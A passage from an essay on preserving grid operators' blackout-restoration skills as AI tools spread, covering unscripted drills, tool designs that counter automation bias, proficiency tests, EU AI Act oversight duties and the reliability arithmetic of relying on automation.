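AI could produce many such surprises for grid crews. A language model might write a story in which a black start unit trips, a field crew reports the wrong breaker, and a neighbouring company withdraws its offer of power. A conventional simulator would then calculate the effects on voltage and frequency, because a plausible story may be electrically impossible. Another program should check that the grid crew has at least one way to recover.

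If the instructor doesn't know the scenario either, operators can't pick up hints from the instructor's questions or tone. They also have to decide whether an odd reading is a failed instrument or a real fault. But a random generator can only combine failures that its model represents, so it could miss a problem like the one at Quarantine.

No published experiment appears to compare grid crews trained on AI-generated blackouts with crews trained on ordinary ones. The closest work, at PNNL, is about how to teach and measure judgment. PNNL's example 12-hour course begins with a simulated event that operators handle without guidance. They then learn to assess the situation, draw conclusions and choose an action, with a simulator exercise and a debriefing for each skill. At the end, several operators work through a case together.

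The course also tests whether operators can identify the assumptions behind their conclusions. This skill is useful in a restart, when a crew may assume that an open breaker means a damaged line. Fallon presents the method and the lessons from earlier sessions but does not compare trained and untrained crews.

When companies take part, PNNL rewards them with credit towards their operators' NERC certificates. Regulators could encourage unscripted drills in the same way, at little cost and without waiting for a new standard.

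### Software that leaves the operator something to do

Drills take up a few days a year, while operators may use an AI tool on every shift. The design of the tool could therefore affect their skills more than any drill. Designers have proposed several ways to keep operators thinking:

- The tool can show its reasons, which helps only if the operator can check them against something else.
- It can hide its recommendation until the operator has entered one, with a way to skip this step in an emergency. The operator can learn from any difference between the two answers.
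- It can offer several plans for the operator to weigh. One might restore power sooner while another keeps more generation in reserve.

There is almost no evidence from control rooms on which of these methods works. PNNL's early trial of machine-learning advice had only one participant, and Viebahn and colleagues haven't reported tests of their designs. Asking operators to commit to a plan before they see the AI's advice has the clearest rationale of the three, because it makes them practise the judgment they might lose. A company could try this for a few months on routine congestion, then compare the operators' unaided plans with those of a similar group that hadn't tried it.

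Kluge describes a tool that directs the operator's eyes to the right control and displays the next step, such as switching on a heater and confirming the command. She thinks this might partly compensate for skills that have gone unused. It could help a tired operator halfway through a long procedure, but not once the screen went dark or the procedure no longer fitted the grid. A printed checklist gives some of the same help without electricity.

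Training can also teach operators how far to trust a tool. PNNL has designed lessons in which operators separate the cases a machine-learning program classified correctly from those it got wrong, and note what the errors have in common. An operator who knows that a forecast fails after long outages has a specific reason to check it during a restart, which should be more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

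### Requiring proof

Voluntary practice tends to get skipped when a control room is short-staffed. A regulator could instead require each operator, or each crew, to restart part of a simulated grid with the decision software off. The FAA says airlines should regularly evaluate whether their pilots can fly by hand. The North American grid standards have no equivalent for restoration.

Scoring such a test is harder than it sounds. PNNL's measure of whether an operator opened displays in the right order is

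order accuracy = L / K

where K is the number of displays on both the operator's list and the ideal list, and L is the length of the longest series that appears in the same order on both. Suppose the ideal order is frequency, generation, voltage, alarms, and the operator starts with voltage and then opens frequency, generation and alarms. K is 4 and L is 3, so the score is 0.75. But starting with voltage might have been perfectly sensible. A restart has many good sequences, so an examiner should mainly judge results: whether frequency and voltage stayed within limits, whether the nuclear plants got power in time, and whether the crew lost an island.

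The rule would need an outside examiner, such as the reliability coordinator, because a company that writes its own test has a reason to make it easy. It would also need a plan for operators who fail, since a control room can't remove half its staff from duty. Retraining and a second attempt would be a reasonable first response. The industry has already resisted reporting drill results, so it would probably resist a pass mark too.

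The EU's AI Act instead regulates the tool and the person supervising it. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a safety component in electricity supply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not all AI in the listed sectors is high-risk. The Act describes a safety component of critical infrastructure as something that protects the infrastructure or people but isn't needed for the system to function. A program that disconnects customers to keep a grid island from collapsing might qualify, but a demand forecast probably wouldn't. Lawyers could argue either way about a tool that suggests restoration routes.

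These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new date applies to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections include the duty of human oversight.

Under that duty, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, override them and stop them. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. That competence is in supervising the tool, and the Act doesn't require proof that the supervisor could do the tool's job. An operator could spot a bad recommendation and stop the software, as the law intends, but not know which breaker to close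 next.

### Relying on tested automation instead

Perhaps companies should stop trying to preserve a skill that people almost never use. Software's performance doesn't decline between blackouts or after 12 hours of work, and engineers can test it on thousands of simulated restarts. An automatic controller can balance a small island faster than any person. The money now spent on drills could pay for batteries, better communications and frequent tests on real equipment.

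Ideally, a company would isolate a real cranking path and have the software energise it in the same order as in an emergency, start the next plant and pick up real load. Engineers would then repeat the test with delayed signals, missing measurements and a failed generator. Britain's zone controller has passed a real but easier trial. The automation needs stricter tests than people do, because the same fault could disable every control room that uses the software.

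A simple calculation shows how much depends on reliability. Suppose a skilled crew restores a grid in 16 hours and automation does it in 8. If the automation fails and nobody has the skill to take over, the restart takes 72 hours. With a probability of failure p, the average is

8(1 − p) + 72p = 8 + 64p hours

This is less than 16 hours if p is below 12.5%. With these invented but plausible numbers, automation without a skilled crew could be faster on average than a skilled crew, even if it failed one time in ten.

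Proving that it is that reliable would take many tests. A company would need 23 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 12.5%, because 0.875²³ is just under 0.05. Showing a rate below 5% with the same confidence would take 59. At one test every three years, a single site would need more than 60 years to complete the shorter series. Companies with identical systems could pool their results, but only if the tests resembled a real blackout.

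The average also doesn't show how much worse a blackout would be if the automation failed. Suppose a skilled crew could then take over and finish the restart in 18 hours. At a 5% failure rate, keeping that crew would shorten the average blackout by only 2.7 hours, from 11.2 to 8.5. But when the automation failed, the crew would shorten the blackout by 54 hours, from 72 to 18. Water, communications and fuel supplies could fail during those extra two days.

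Staff without restart skills would have a written plan they had never carried out, and substation batteries would run down while they worked out what to do. Even if a neighbouring grid could supply power, someone would have to control the voltage and choose which blocks of load to reconnect. Experts from other companies could help by telephone if the lines worked, though they wouldn't know the local network.

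A company could reduce this risk by training fewer people much more intensively. A small restoration team could practise every week while ordinary operators run the grid with AI. The team would need enough members for at least two shifts, and they would have to live near the control room or be able to work from a backup site.

Even NESO, which helped develop the zone controller, wants local staff to keep practising without it. A company whose automation has passed hard tests could justify a smaller trained crew, but it would need a much longer record of success before it could safely operate without one.
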